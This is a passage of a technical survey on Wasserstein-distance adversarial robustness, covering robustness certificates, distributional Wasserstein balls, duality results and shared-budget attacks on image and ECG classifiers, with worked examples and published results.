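Wegel and colleagues used flows to certify an ordinary network without noise. Applying a flow to an image takes only addition and subtraction, so they could merge this step into the network's first layer. Moving mass between neighbouring pixels changes a unit's input by the amount moved times the difference between the two pixels' weights. So with a budget of ε in grid distance, a unit's input can change by at most ε times the largest difference between the weights of neighbouring pixels.

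For the unit that adds up the left half of the image, the weights are 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The largest difference is 1, so a budget of 0.01 changes the sum by at most 0.01, the correct answer that the pixel intervals did not give. Once the first-layer bounds account for the shared budget, intervals work well enough deeper in the network.

After this change, any program that certifies networks against ℓ1 attacks can compute the certificate. Wegel and colleagues used FROWN, which bounds each layer's output between linear functions, and tested it on 100 MNIST digits with a three-layer network. The certified radii were about four times those from smoothing, for networks with similar accuracy (around 98%). The real advantage may be smaller, because Wegel and colleagues measure grid distance, while Levine and Feizi's published radii are in straight-line distance. If the comparison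 did not correct for this, the factor is about 2.8.

The ℓ1 ball of flows also includes some that would leave pixels with negative brightness. Excluding these gives the attacker fewer options and, in one example with a linear classifier, increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. With this restriction and a program that always finds a proof when one exists, the method would give the exact robust radius. Such programs are too slow for large networks, and even FROWN gives much weaker bounds as networks get deeper. Smoothing does not have this problem, so it is better suited to deep networks.

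### Heartbeat signals

The one-dimensional case applies directly to time series, where mass moves between moments instead of pixels. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* attacks classifiers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). W₁ takes little computation with the cumulative-sum formula, so the attack needs no Sinkhorn iteration. After each PGD step, the attack clips the signal to an ℓ∞ ball and then reduces W₁ by gradient descent until it is within the budget.

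The highest success rates were 100% on a dataset with five classes, and 62% and 74% on two datasets with two classes. On the two-class datasets, the success rate sometimes fell when the attacker had a larger budget, so the attack failed to find some adversarial examples that existed.

The study then tested Wasserstein smoothing as a defence, with limited success. With σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies, all the signals had certificates at radii below about 0.01, but the certified share fell quickly at larger radii. Some of the larger certificates are doubtful, because even 100 unanimous votes support a radius of only about 0.012 at 95% confidence, and the study plots certified accuracy beyond 0.1 without confidence limits.

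Smoothing also recovered the correct label for some signals that had fooled the undefended classifiers. It helped most when the attack had moved little mass, and hardly at all in some settings. The attacker had targeted the undefended classifier, which makes this an easier test than attacking the smoothed classifier itself, as Levine and Feizi did.

### Certificates since 2021

As of late 2026, the method of Wegel and colleagues appears to be the only new certificate for the pixel-mass ball since Wasserstein smoothing. Their experiments were small, and no one has published certificates for ImageNet photographs using either method. Levine and Feizi have since worked on the distributional ball. In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (2023), Kumar, Levine and colleagues again add noise to the input, but they certify a model's accuracy when the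 whole data distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance.

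## What changes when the adversary moves the data distribution?

The adversary now moves probability between possible inputs instead of brightness between pixels. Let P be the reference distribution, usually a test set of n equally weighted examples. An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and the cost of moving it is

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x′ − x‖ if y′ = y, and ∞ otherwise.

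The norm is usually ℓ∞ or ℓ2, taken over the whole image. The distributional ball of radius ε contains every distribution Q with Wₚ(P, Q) ≤ ε. The infinite cost of changing a label rules out mislabelling and also forces every distribution in the ball to have the same share of each label as P, so a test set with more cats and fewer dogs is outside the ball at any radius.

### The W∞ ball gives ordinary adversarial risk

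Adversarial risk is the error rate of a classifier when every input may be perturbed within the threat model. For a general loss ℓ, it is the average over P of the largest loss within ε of each input:

E_P[ max ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

The worst expected loss over a W∞ ball of radius ε is the same number. The proof has two halves.

1. Move every input to the worst point within ε of it, and call the resulting distribution Q. This plan moves no mass further than ε, so Q is in the W∞ ball. Its expected loss is the adversarial risk, so the worst loss over the ball is at least that large.
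2. Take any Q in the ball. Some plan turns P into Q without moving any mass further than ε or changing a label. Wherever the mass from (x, y) ends up, its loss is at most the largest loss within ε of x. Averaging over P shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the adversarial risk.

Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved this equality in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They also showed that for any smaller p, the worst loss over the Wₚ ball is at least the adversarial risk. The first half of the proof also covers that case, because if no point moves further than ε, the average movement can't exceed ε.

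The second half assumes that some plan has no move longer than ε. But W∞ is a limit over plans, and for some distances, plans can approach the limit without any of them reaching it. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, construct such a distance, for which the worst loss over the ball is 1 but the per-input formula gives 0. They prove that the two values are equal for continuous distances, which include the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

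A subtler problem is that adversarial risk may be undefined. It depends on the probability of the set of inputs within ε of a misclassified one, and only *measurable* sets have probabilities. Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that a Borel set, the standard kind of measurable set, can have an ε-neighbourhood that is not Borel. They report that neglecting this has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers. They fix the problem by extending the probability distribution to a slightly larger family of sets. For binary classification, the risk is then well defined for every Borel decision region and equals the worst error over the W∞ ball.

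Another remedy is to count every point whose distance from the error region is at most ε, since that set is always measurable. But this can include points that the adversary would have to move further than ε. For example, if a classifier is wrong on all numbers strictly between 0 and 1, a point at −ε is at distance ε from the error region but has to move slightly further than ε to get inside. Pydi and Jog prove that the extra points make no difference when the data have a probability density. None of this affects accuracy measured on a finite test set, where every set of inputs has a well-defined probability.

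### An average budget lets the adversary choose its targets

For finite p, the limit applies to the dataset as a whole. If the adversary moves each input xᵢ to x′ᵢ, the constraint is

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

To see the effect on accuracy, take four equally weighted inputs that a classifier gets right, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from the nearest misclassified point, and let ε = 0.2.

Under W∞, the adversary can reach the first two inputs and not the others, so robust accuracy is 50%. Under W₁ and W₂, the adversary has to decide how to spend the budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that this is a *fractional knapsack* problem, like filling a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be divided. Let vᵢ be the mass that the adversary moves from input i to its nearest misclassified point,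 at distance dᵢ. The problem is to

maximise Σᵢ vᵢ subject to Σᵢ vᵢ dᵢᵖ ≤ εᵖ and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/n.

Each unit of mass moved across the decision boundary adds the same amount to the error rate, so the optimal attack is greedy. The adversary moves all the mass at the input nearest the boundary, then at the next nearest, and stops when the transport budget runs out.

| Distance | Moved under W∞ | W₂ cost of moving it all | Moved under W₂ | W₁ cost of moving it all | Moved under W₁ |
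|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all | 0.0025 | all | 0.025 | all |
| 0.2 | all | 0.01 | all | 0.05 | all |
| 0.4 | none | 0.04 | 68.75% | 0.1 | all |
| 0.8 | none | 0.16 | none | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Budget | 0.2 for each input | 0.04 in total | | 0.2 in total | |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | | 32.8% | | 21.9% |

Under W₂, moving the first two inputs uses 0.0125 of the transport budget, leaving 0.0275. Moving the third in full would take 0.04, so the adversary moves only 68.75% of its mass. Under W₁, moving the first three inputs uses 0.175, and the remaining 0.025 is enough to move an eighth of the fourth input's mass.

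A real image can't be partly moved, but this hardly matters on a large dataset. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) proves that if a worst-case distribution exists for n data points, there is one that splits at most one of them. With four inputs, forbidding splits would raise robust accuracy to 50% under W₂ and 25% under W₁, but with 10,000 test images it would change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

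Robust accuracy differs just as much between the balls for real networks. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* attacks a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 84.6% of unaltered images correctly, using the ℓ∞ distance between images and ε = 8/255. The strongest attack tested under each distance reduced accuracy to 55.5% for W∞, 25.2% for W₂ and 12.9% for W₁. These are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the greedy method needs the exact distance from each image to its nearest misclassified point, and an attack can only overestimate it.

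### The balls can rank two classifiers in opposite orders

Suppose that for a second classifier, all four inputs are 0.21 away from misclassification. At ε = 0.2, a W∞ adversary cannot cause any errors, so this classifier's robust accuracy is 100%, twice that of the first. But a W₁ adversary can move 0.2/0.21, or 95.2%, of the mass to points that are misclassified.

| Distances to misclassification | W∞ | W₂ | W₁ |
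|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 50% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 100% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The W∞ result depends only on how many inputs are within ε of an error, so a distance of 0.21 counts the same as 10. Under W₁, the error rate reaches ρ only if ε is large enough for the adversary to move the most vulnerable share ρ of the data into error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright express this with the *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance that here means the average distance to misclassification among the closest share ρ of inputs. The worst error rate is at most ρ exactly when ρ times this average is at least ε.

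Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a finite dataset and a small enough W₁ radius, the best classifier makes as few errors as possible on the original data and, among classifiers that do so, has the largest *margin*, the shortest distance a correctly classified input must move to become misclassified. Under W∞, by contrast, any classifier with no errors and a margin greater than ε already has a perfect score, so the objective doesn't reward a wider margin. Their result holds for the exact minimiser, which nobody can compute for a large neural network.

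### Strong duality puts a price on distance

The shared budget links all the examples, which seems to require solving for every attack at once. *Strong duality* removes the link. For any p from 1 up to but not including infinity, and any ε above zero, the worst expected loss over the Wₚ ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λεᵖ + E_P[ max over x′ of ( ℓ(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖ᵖ ) ] }.

Blanchet and Murthy proved a general version in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2019), and Gao and Kleywegt also proved one. For a given multiplier λ, the attacker chooses, separately for each example, the input that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance moved. This penalty replaces a fixed limit on movement, and only the shared λ connects the examples.

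Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that also explains where the multiplier λ comes from. The worst expected loss, plotted against the budget εᵖ, is a rising concave curve. It is concave because an equal mixture of two distributions has a transport cost no greater than the average of their budgets, and an expected loss equal to the average of theirs. A concave curve is the lower edge of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope λ meets the vertical axis at the largest possible value of expected loss minus λ times transport cost. This maximisation has no budget constraint, so it separates into one problem for each example. Minimising the tangent's height at the chosen budget over λ then gives the worst expected loss.

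In the four-input example, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the adversary's net gain from attacking an input at distance d is max(0, 1 − λdᵖ). Under W₁, the best multiplier is λ = 1/0.8 = 1.25, which gives net gains of 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 for the four inputs. The formula gives 1.25 × 0.2 + (0.875 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.781, which matches the greedy error rate of 78.1%. The greedy method split the fourth input, since the adversary neither gains nor loses by moving it at this λ.

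A value of λ that isn't optimal still gives a valid upper bound. With λ = 2.5, the formula gives 0.8125, so the error rate cannot exceed 81.25%. Duality can therefore provide certificates if we can find the maximum over x′ or prove an upper bound on it. If we use PGD to estimate the maximum and it misses the worst input, the result may be too low to be a valid upper bound. Sinha and colleagues fix λ in advance and train on the penalised loss instead of solving for the λ that matches a chosen radius.

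W∞ limits each example's perturbation separately, so there is no Lagrange multiplier for a shared limit. The error curve is also no longer concave. In the example, the W∞ error rate jumps by 25 percentage points as ε passes each of the four distances, while under W₁ and W₂ it rises continuously until every input is misclassified.

### Linear regression shows when sharing matters

In linear regression, the gap between the two kinds of budget has an exact formula. The model predicts y as β·x, and the loss is the squared error. Let rᵢ = |β·xᵢ − yᵢ| be the error on example i before any attack, and let b be the dual norm of β, which is the most the prediction can change per unit of movement in x. If the adversary moves xᵢ by tᵢ in the worst direction, the error grows to rᵢ + b tᵢ.

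Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that for every p from 2 to infinity, the worst expected loss is the largest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + b tᵢ)² subject to ((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

This is ordinary adversarial regression with a separate allowance for each example and a limit on the allowances together. No example needs to be split. The two ends of the range have closed forms:

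W∞: (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + εb)²
W₂: (√((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + εb)².

Once the squares are multiplied out, both losses contain the original mean squared error and the term ε²b². The remaining term is 2εb times the mean absolute error for W∞ and times the root mean square error for W₂. The two losses are therefore equal when all the errors have the same size, and the W₂ loss is larger when some examples fit much worse than others.

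If two examples have errors of 0 and 2, with b = 1 and ε = 1, the W∞ adversary moves each by 1, for an average loss of (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The W₂ adversary moves only the second, by √2, for an average loss of (0 + 3.414²)/2 = 5.83. In general, the W₂ adversary moves each example in proportion to its existing error.

Letting the adversary share its budget across inputs matters less in regression than in the classification example. A classifier's error rate rises only when an input reaches a misclassified point, so the adversary gains by concentrating its movement on fewer inputs. In regression, every bit of movement raises the loss. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their mean absolute value is about 80% of their root mean square, so sharing the budget changes only the middle term, by about a fifth. Stefansson and colleagues also prove error bounds that depend on sample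 size in the same way across the whole range of p. With ℓ∞ movement, the W₂ case is the square-root Lasso, an established method for fitting models with few non-zero coefficients.

When p is below 2, the worst-case average loss is infinite whenever β is not zero. For example, an adversary limited to a W₁ distance of ε can move a share ε/T of the data by a distance T. This adds roughly (ε/T) × b²T² = εb²T to the average loss, which grows without limit as T increases. Gao and Kleywegt give the general rule that if the loss grows faster than the pth power of distance, no finite penalty on moving data keeps the worst-case loss finite. A zero–one loss avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

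### What a shared radius means for security

For most attacks on individual inputs, W∞ is the more realistic model. Someone who alters a photograph to fool a filter has to keep that photograph looking normal, and can't change it more just because other photographs were changed less. A shared budget suits an attacker who spreads a fixed amount of effort over many inputs, such as a spammer running a campaign. Such an attacker doesn't need to see every input in advance. They only need the right cutoff distance, and can then attack every input closer than that to the decision boundary and ignore the rest.

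A shared budget also permits large changes to individual images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. An adversary with a W₁ radius of 8/255 can therefore replace 3.1% of a test set with any images it chooses, while a W₂ radius of 8/255 allows it to replace 0.1%. The labels stay fixed, so if the adversary turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, the answer "cat" counts as an error. Any classifier that uses at least two labels loses at least 3.1 percentage points of accuracy to this W₁ adversary, even if it never makes a mistake that a person would recognise.

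The argument for using a W₁ or W₂ ball is that a bound on the expected loss over the ball also bounds adversarial risk at the same ε, since an adversary with a shared budget is stronger than one with a separate budget for each image. The bound may be very loose. In the four-input example, it guarantees 21.9% accuracy, while the true figure under W∞ is 50%. Training against the stronger adversary also does not necessarily give the best per-image robustness. In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiment, a network trained with an ordinary iterated attack on each image resisted per-image attacks better than their networks trained with a shared W₂ budget. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the optimum, or that training with a shared budget may allow more per-image loss to resist the stronger adversary.

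### What it means for distribution shift

The case for a shared budget is stronger for distribution shift, because new data rarely differ from old data by the same amount everywhere, and a limit on average movement allows for a few large differences. Gao and Kleywegt also compare Wasserstein balls with balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite dataset contains only reweighted versions of the existing examples, so it includes no altered images and therefore no new adversarial examples.

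Their illustration uses the share of an image's pixels at each of 256 grey levels. A camera that loses contrast records a slightly compressed version of the true histogram. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded histogram and the true one is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 for the histogram of an image too dark to make out. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded histogram that is large enough to contain the true one therefore also contains the dark one. Under W₁, the true histogram is closer, at a distance of 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

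Staib and Jegelka also use the triangle inequality to extend robustness bounds to unseen data. If the population is within ε₁ of the training set in Wₚ, a bound over a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the training set also bounds the loss when an attacker moves each new input by up to ε₂. This is hard to use for images because ε₁ can't be smaller than the average distance from a new image to its nearest training image, which for varied photographs is far larger than the radii that attackers use. And if changing a label has infinite transport cost, ε₁ is infinite unless the training set has exactly the same class proportions as the population. A finite cost would fix this, but would also let the adversary mislabel data.

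The Wasserstein ball can also be a poor description of real shifts. Its worst distribution pushes vulnerable inputs just across one classifier's decision boundary, and no change of camera or weather is aimed at that boundary. The ball can also exclude mild changes. Moving a camera so that every picture shifts by one pixel can change a high-contrast image by an ℓ∞ distance close to 1, about thirty times the usual radius of 8/255. Gao and Kleywegt advise choosing the set of distributions to suit the application, and for images that means choosing the distance between inputs as carefully as p or ε.

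## How is accuracy attacked under a shared transport budget?

The greedy knapsack rule gives the best way to share one budget across a test set, but it requires each input's exact distance to misclassification, which nobody can compute for a large network. Published attacks on the distributional ball therefore use approximations, and the choice of approximation can change the measured accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

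### Moving each image according to its gradient

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, 2023) point out that earlier papers used the distributional ball to motivate training methods, but tested the trained networks with attacks that limit the change to each image separately. Their attack starts from a formula for how fast the worst expected loss rises as the ball's radius grows from zero, which they adapted from a 2021 result by Bartl and colleagues.

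Let J(x, y) be the network's loss on an example and V(ε) the worst expected loss over the Wₚ ball of radius ε, with p greater than 1. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the loss has a limited slope, then

V(ε) = V(0) + εΥ + o(ε), where Υ = (E_P ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖_*^q)^(1/q).

The term o(ε) is an error that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. The dual norm ‖·‖_* of the gradient measures how fast the loss can rise per unit of movement. For movement measured in the ℓ∞ norm, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

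To achieve this rise, the attacker moves each input in its own steepest direction by a distance of

tᵢ = ε (‖∇ₓJ(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖_* / Υ)^(q−1).

Under W∞, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every input moves by ε. Under W₂, q is 2 and each input moves in proportion to the size of its gradient. For two images with gradient sizes 1 and 7, Υ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5 under W₂, so the images move by 0.2ε and 1.4ε, and the average loss rises by about 5ε. A W∞ attacker moves both images by ε and raises the average loss by about 4ε.

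Wasserstein PGD repeats this move in small steps. After each step, it must return the whole set of altered images to the ball. Calculating the Wasserstein distance exactly means finding the matching between original and altered images that moves the images least, which takes a lot of computation for a large test set. Bai and colleagues instead pair each image with its own altered copy. If the root mean square movement d exceeds ε, they multiply every image's displacement by ε/d. This pairing can overestimate the true distance but never underestimate it, so the result is always inside the ball. Under W∞ with ℓ∞ movement, the method becomes ordinary PGD, and a single step is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε.

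### Keeping the budget away from existing errors

The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Its gradient tends to be large for images the network gets badly wrong and small for those it gets confidently right. A W₂ attack on cross-entropy therefore uses much of its budget on images the network already misclassifies, which raises the loss but not the error rate.

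Bai and colleagues avoid this with a rectified loss. It builds on the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), which compares the gap between the correct label's score and its best rival's with the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be the three highest scores. The rectified loss is

−(z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) if the network is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct label has the highest, the loss is −0.5. The loss rises to zero as the highest-scoring wrong label catches up, then stays there. Once an image is misclassified, its gradient is zero and the attack stops perturbing it.

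Bai and colleagues tested this on RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. For comparison, they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that limits the change to each image separately and so corresponds to W∞. The table gives average accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Distance between images and radius | AutoAttack, W∞ | W₂, cross-entropy | W₂, DLR | W₂, rectified DLR |
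|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 61.7 |

At the same radius, robust accuracy can't be higher under W₂ than under W∞. In the ℓ∞ row, however, the W₂ attacks with cross-entropy and plain DLR left accuracy above AutoAttack's 57.7%, so they missed errors well within their budget. Only the W₂ attack with the rectified loss brought accuracy below 57.7%.

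The W₂ attack also changed the ranking of some networks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a network from Rebuffi and colleagues kept 66.6% accuracy under W∞, and one from Gowal and colleagues kept 66.1%. Under W₂, the Rebuffi network fell to 48.0% and the Gowal network only to 59.3%. These accuracies come from one attack, so part of the 11-point gap could reflect how well that attack was suited to each network rather than a difference in robustness.

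### A fast estimate of robust accuracy

Bai and colleagues also use the sensitivity formula to estimate robust accuracy without a full attack. Let A be the accuracy on unaltered images, A_ε the robust accuracy, and L the average loss on images that the network already gets wrong. Their lower bound is

A_ε / A ≥ (L − V(ε)) / (L − V(0)) + o(ε).

Suppose a network is 80% accurate, with an average loss of 0.2 on correct images and 2.2 on errors. Its average loss over all images is V(0) = 0.6. If the worst attack raises this to 0.8, the ratio is (2.2 − 0.8)/(2.2 − 0.6) = 0.875, so the estimate of robust accuracy is 0.875 × 80% = 70%. The reasoning is that turning a typical correct image into a typical error adds 2 to its loss, so a rise of 0.2 in the average is enough to turn at most 10% of the images into errors.

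However, an adversarial example may not be a typical error, because an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary may have a loss only slightly higher than before. If each new error in the earlier example added 0.5 to the loss instead of 2, new errors on 40% of the images could produce the same rise in average loss. Bai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the correctly classified and misclassified groups each keep almost the same distribution under attack. They explain that this requires a small enough attack to succeed only rarely, which is a strong assumption about networks that adversarial examples fool.

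The estimate took at most 1.5 seconds per 100 images, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds, depending on the network. It worked well at small radii, but at the standard W∞ radius of 8/255 the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, so it was invalid for them. Bai and colleagues explain that the linear formula underestimates the loss at this radius. Estimating V(ε) with a multi-step attack improves the result, but an attack can also underestimate the worst loss and so make the bound too high.

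Bai and colleagues call the bounds "asymptotically certified" in the conference version, which adds experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But they don't bound the o(ε) term, so the formula doesn't certify accuracy at any particular radius.

Their guarantees for unseen data rely on a bound on the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of N examples and the population. For inputs with n dimensions, this bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

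### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, use entropic regularisation to construct attacks within the W₁ ball. They give each image xᵢ a single altered copy vᵢ and limit the average ℓ1 distance between the two. The resulting attack can be no stronger than the best attack over the full ball, which may split an image's probability among several destinations.

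They then write each ℓ1 distance as a transport problem. For images whose pixels sum to 1, let Pᵢ be a plan that turns xᵢ into vᵢ, with an entry Pᵢⱼₖ for the brightness that goes from pixel j to pixel k. The regularised problem is to

minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ J(vᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σᵢⱼₖ Pᵢⱼₖ log Pᵢⱼₖ
subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨Pᵢ, C⟩ ≤ ε, with row sums xᵢ and column sums vᵢ for each plan.

The cost matrix C sets the cost of every move between different pixels to 2, regardless of distance. The optimal plan therefore has a cost of exactly ‖xᵢ − vᵢ‖₁, which is twice the brightness moved. The Wasserstein ball is distributional, despite the resemblance to a pixel-mass attack, and the plans are used to compute ℓ1 distances within it.

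The *Partial Sinkhorn* algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss at each altered image, and treat the loss as linear around that image.
2. For a multiplier γ shared by all the images, set Pᵢⱼₖ = xᵢⱼ exp(gᵢₖ/λ − γCⱼₖ) / Σₘ exp(gᵢₘ/λ − γCⱼₘ).
3. Adjust γ by Newton's method and recompute the plans until their average cost meets the budget.
4. Add up each plan's columns to get the new images, and return to the first step.

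Unlike in ordinary Sinkhorn, only the row sums are known in advance. The column multipliers come from the gradient, because the attacker is still choosing the altered image. The formula for the plan has the same form as the regularised step in Wu and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe attack, which finds a separate multiplier for each image, while Partial Sinkhorn uses one for the whole dataset.

Bertolace and colleagues prove that if a subsequence of the iterates converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the regularised problem. Their proof requires the loss to be convex in the input, which is true for a linear classifier with logistic loss but not generally for deep networks. Even with a convex loss, the limit may be only a local optimum.

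They also credit the entropy term with keeping the attack from using its budget on points that are already misclassified. On 1,000 points in two dimensions, the unregularised attack pushed misclassified points to extreme positions, while the regularised one mostly moved points just across the boundary. But the entropy term doesn't depend on the label or the network's prediction. As λ grows, the gradient matters less and the transport plans spread brightness in much the same way for every image, which evens out the movement across images. The rectified loss of Bai and colleagues addresses the problem more directly because it stops pushing an image once the network misclassifies it.

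The tests on real images used linear classifiers that separate the MNIST digits 0 and 1, or 3 and 8. Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more than FGSM for the same average absolute change to the images, especially when that change was small. It needed an average of 7 gradient rounds and 56 inner iterations. The comparison favours Partial Sinkhorn, because its budget limits the average absolute change, while FGSM changes every pixel of every image by the same amount. A harder test was also possible, because an attacker can efficiently compute each image's distance to a linear classifier's boundary and then find the best allocation with the greedy rule. Bertolace and colleagues compared their attack only with FGSM, so its strength relative to other shared-budget attacks remains unknown, as does its strength against deep networks.

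### Finding nearby errors, then spending the budget

Gradient size is a poor guide to which images need only a small perturbation to be misclassified. An image with a steep gradient may be far from the decision boundary, and Wasserstein PGD can use budget on it without changing its predicted label. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* introduces *Wasserstein distributional attacks* (WDA), which first search for errors near each image and then select which ones to use.

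The search runs separately for each correctly classified image. It follows a separate path towards each of the highest-scoring rival labels, of which it uses three on CIFAR-10. Every step has length ε/4 and goes in the direction that most increases the rival's score relative to the correct label's. If the network misclassifies the image within 16 steps, the search has a correctly classified point on one side of the boundary and a misclassified point, or error point, on the other. Eight rounds of bisection then narrow the gap between them, from 2/255 to about 0.00003 when ε = 8/255. The search keeps the error point nearest the original image across all paths.

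These points give upper estimates of the distances that the knapsack rule needs, because a path of gradient steps may not be the shortest way to an error. The search is limited to points within 4ε of the original. The published algorithm also doesn't clip pixels to the valid range, so some of its error points may not be valid images.

The second stage allocates the probability. Let wᵢₛ be the mass that moves from image i to candidate point s, where the candidates include the original image. The linear program is to

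maximise the total mass on misclassified candidates
subject to Σₛ wᵢₛ = 1/N for every i, Σᵢₛ wᵢₛ d(xᵢ, s)ᵖ ≤ εᵖ, and wᵢₛ ≥ 0.

A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints. N constraints preserve the mass of the images and one enforces the shared budget, so the worst distribution needs at most N + 1 support points, and again at most one image is split. Under W∞, the attacker uses any error found within ε.

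The allocation stage also works with points from other attacks. For each attack, the study collected points at radii of ε and 4ε, added points refined by bisection, and used the linear program to choose among them. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 (84.6% on unaltered images) at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The minimum-margin attack in the table tries to reduce the correct label's lead over the other labels.

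| Source of candidate points | W∞ | W₂ | W₁ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby-error search | 58.5 | 25.2 | 12.9 | 4 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.0 | 32.7 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Wasserstein PGD | 62.3 | 31.4 | 18.4 | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 55.5 | 35.0 | 18.9 | 104 |

The balls grow from left to right, which lowers accuracy by construction, so attacks can be compared only within a column. The fall from 58.5% to 25.2% and 12.9% in the first row therefore doesn't show that the attack became stronger.

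AutoAttack was the strongest attack under W∞ and the weakest in the table under the other two distances. Under W∞, an error at distance 0.1ε counts the same as one at ε, so AutoAttack does not need to find the closer one. Under a shared budget, using the closer error leaves more of it for other images.

Without the new allocation stage, Wasserstein PGD left the network 46.7% accurate under W₂. Refining its points and optimising the mass reduced accuracy to 31.4%, and replacing its points with those from the nearby-error search reduced it to 25.2%. The drop to 31.4% isn't due to the linear program alone, since WDA also had more candidates. Across the datasets and the other attacks tested, bisection alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points under W₁ and W₂.

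The study repeated the comparison on 18 networks. The next table compares the nearby-error search with the best mean result from four other attacks, which also used optimised mass. These exclude AutoAttack, which was too slow to run on every network.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Networks | W₂: nearby-error search | W₂: best other | W₁: nearby-error search | W₁: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
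| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

Under W₂, the nearby-error search gave the lowest accuracy on every network, except for a tie at zero on an undefended one. It was less reliable under W₁ on weaker networks. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy to 2.0%, while Wasserstein PGD reduced it to zero. The limit of 4ε is a likely reason, because a W₁ attacker who has already made the network misclassify the easy images has enough budget left to move the last few much further.

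Under these stronger attacks, the ranking of some networks still depended on which distance defined the ball. Against the best attack tested for each distance, a large CIFAR-10 network from Wang and colleagues kept 70.8% accuracy under W∞, five points more than a smaller one from Xu and colleagues. The smaller network was more accurate under W₂, with 40.8% against 38.3%, and under W₁, with 27.7% against 24.9%.

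### When a lower loss means more errors

WDA counts errors when it allocates mass, while most work on WDRO measures the worst expected value of a smoother loss such as cross-entropy. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves two theorems about how much these measures can differ, and both hold for every Wₚ from W₁ to W∞.

The first theorem asks which losses always rank classifiers by robust accuracy, whatever the dataset, radius and pair of classifiers. The only ones that do have the form

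loss = b_y + a × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right), with a > 0.

The offset b_y may depend on the correct label y. It doesn't affect the ranking, because every distribution in the ball has the same share of each label. Cross-entropy doesn't have this form, because it is also lower for more confident correct predictions. A classifier that makes a few errors but is very confident elsewhere can therefore have a lower average loss than one that is always right but less confident. The proof uses any such difference in loss between correct predictions to construct a pair of classifiers that the loss ranks in the wrong order.

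The second theorem shows that, at every positive radius, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers, one with perfect robust accuracy and one with almost none, for which the less accurate classifier has the lower worst expected cross-entropy. The same is true of the DLR loss and, for two labels, the logistic and hinge losses.

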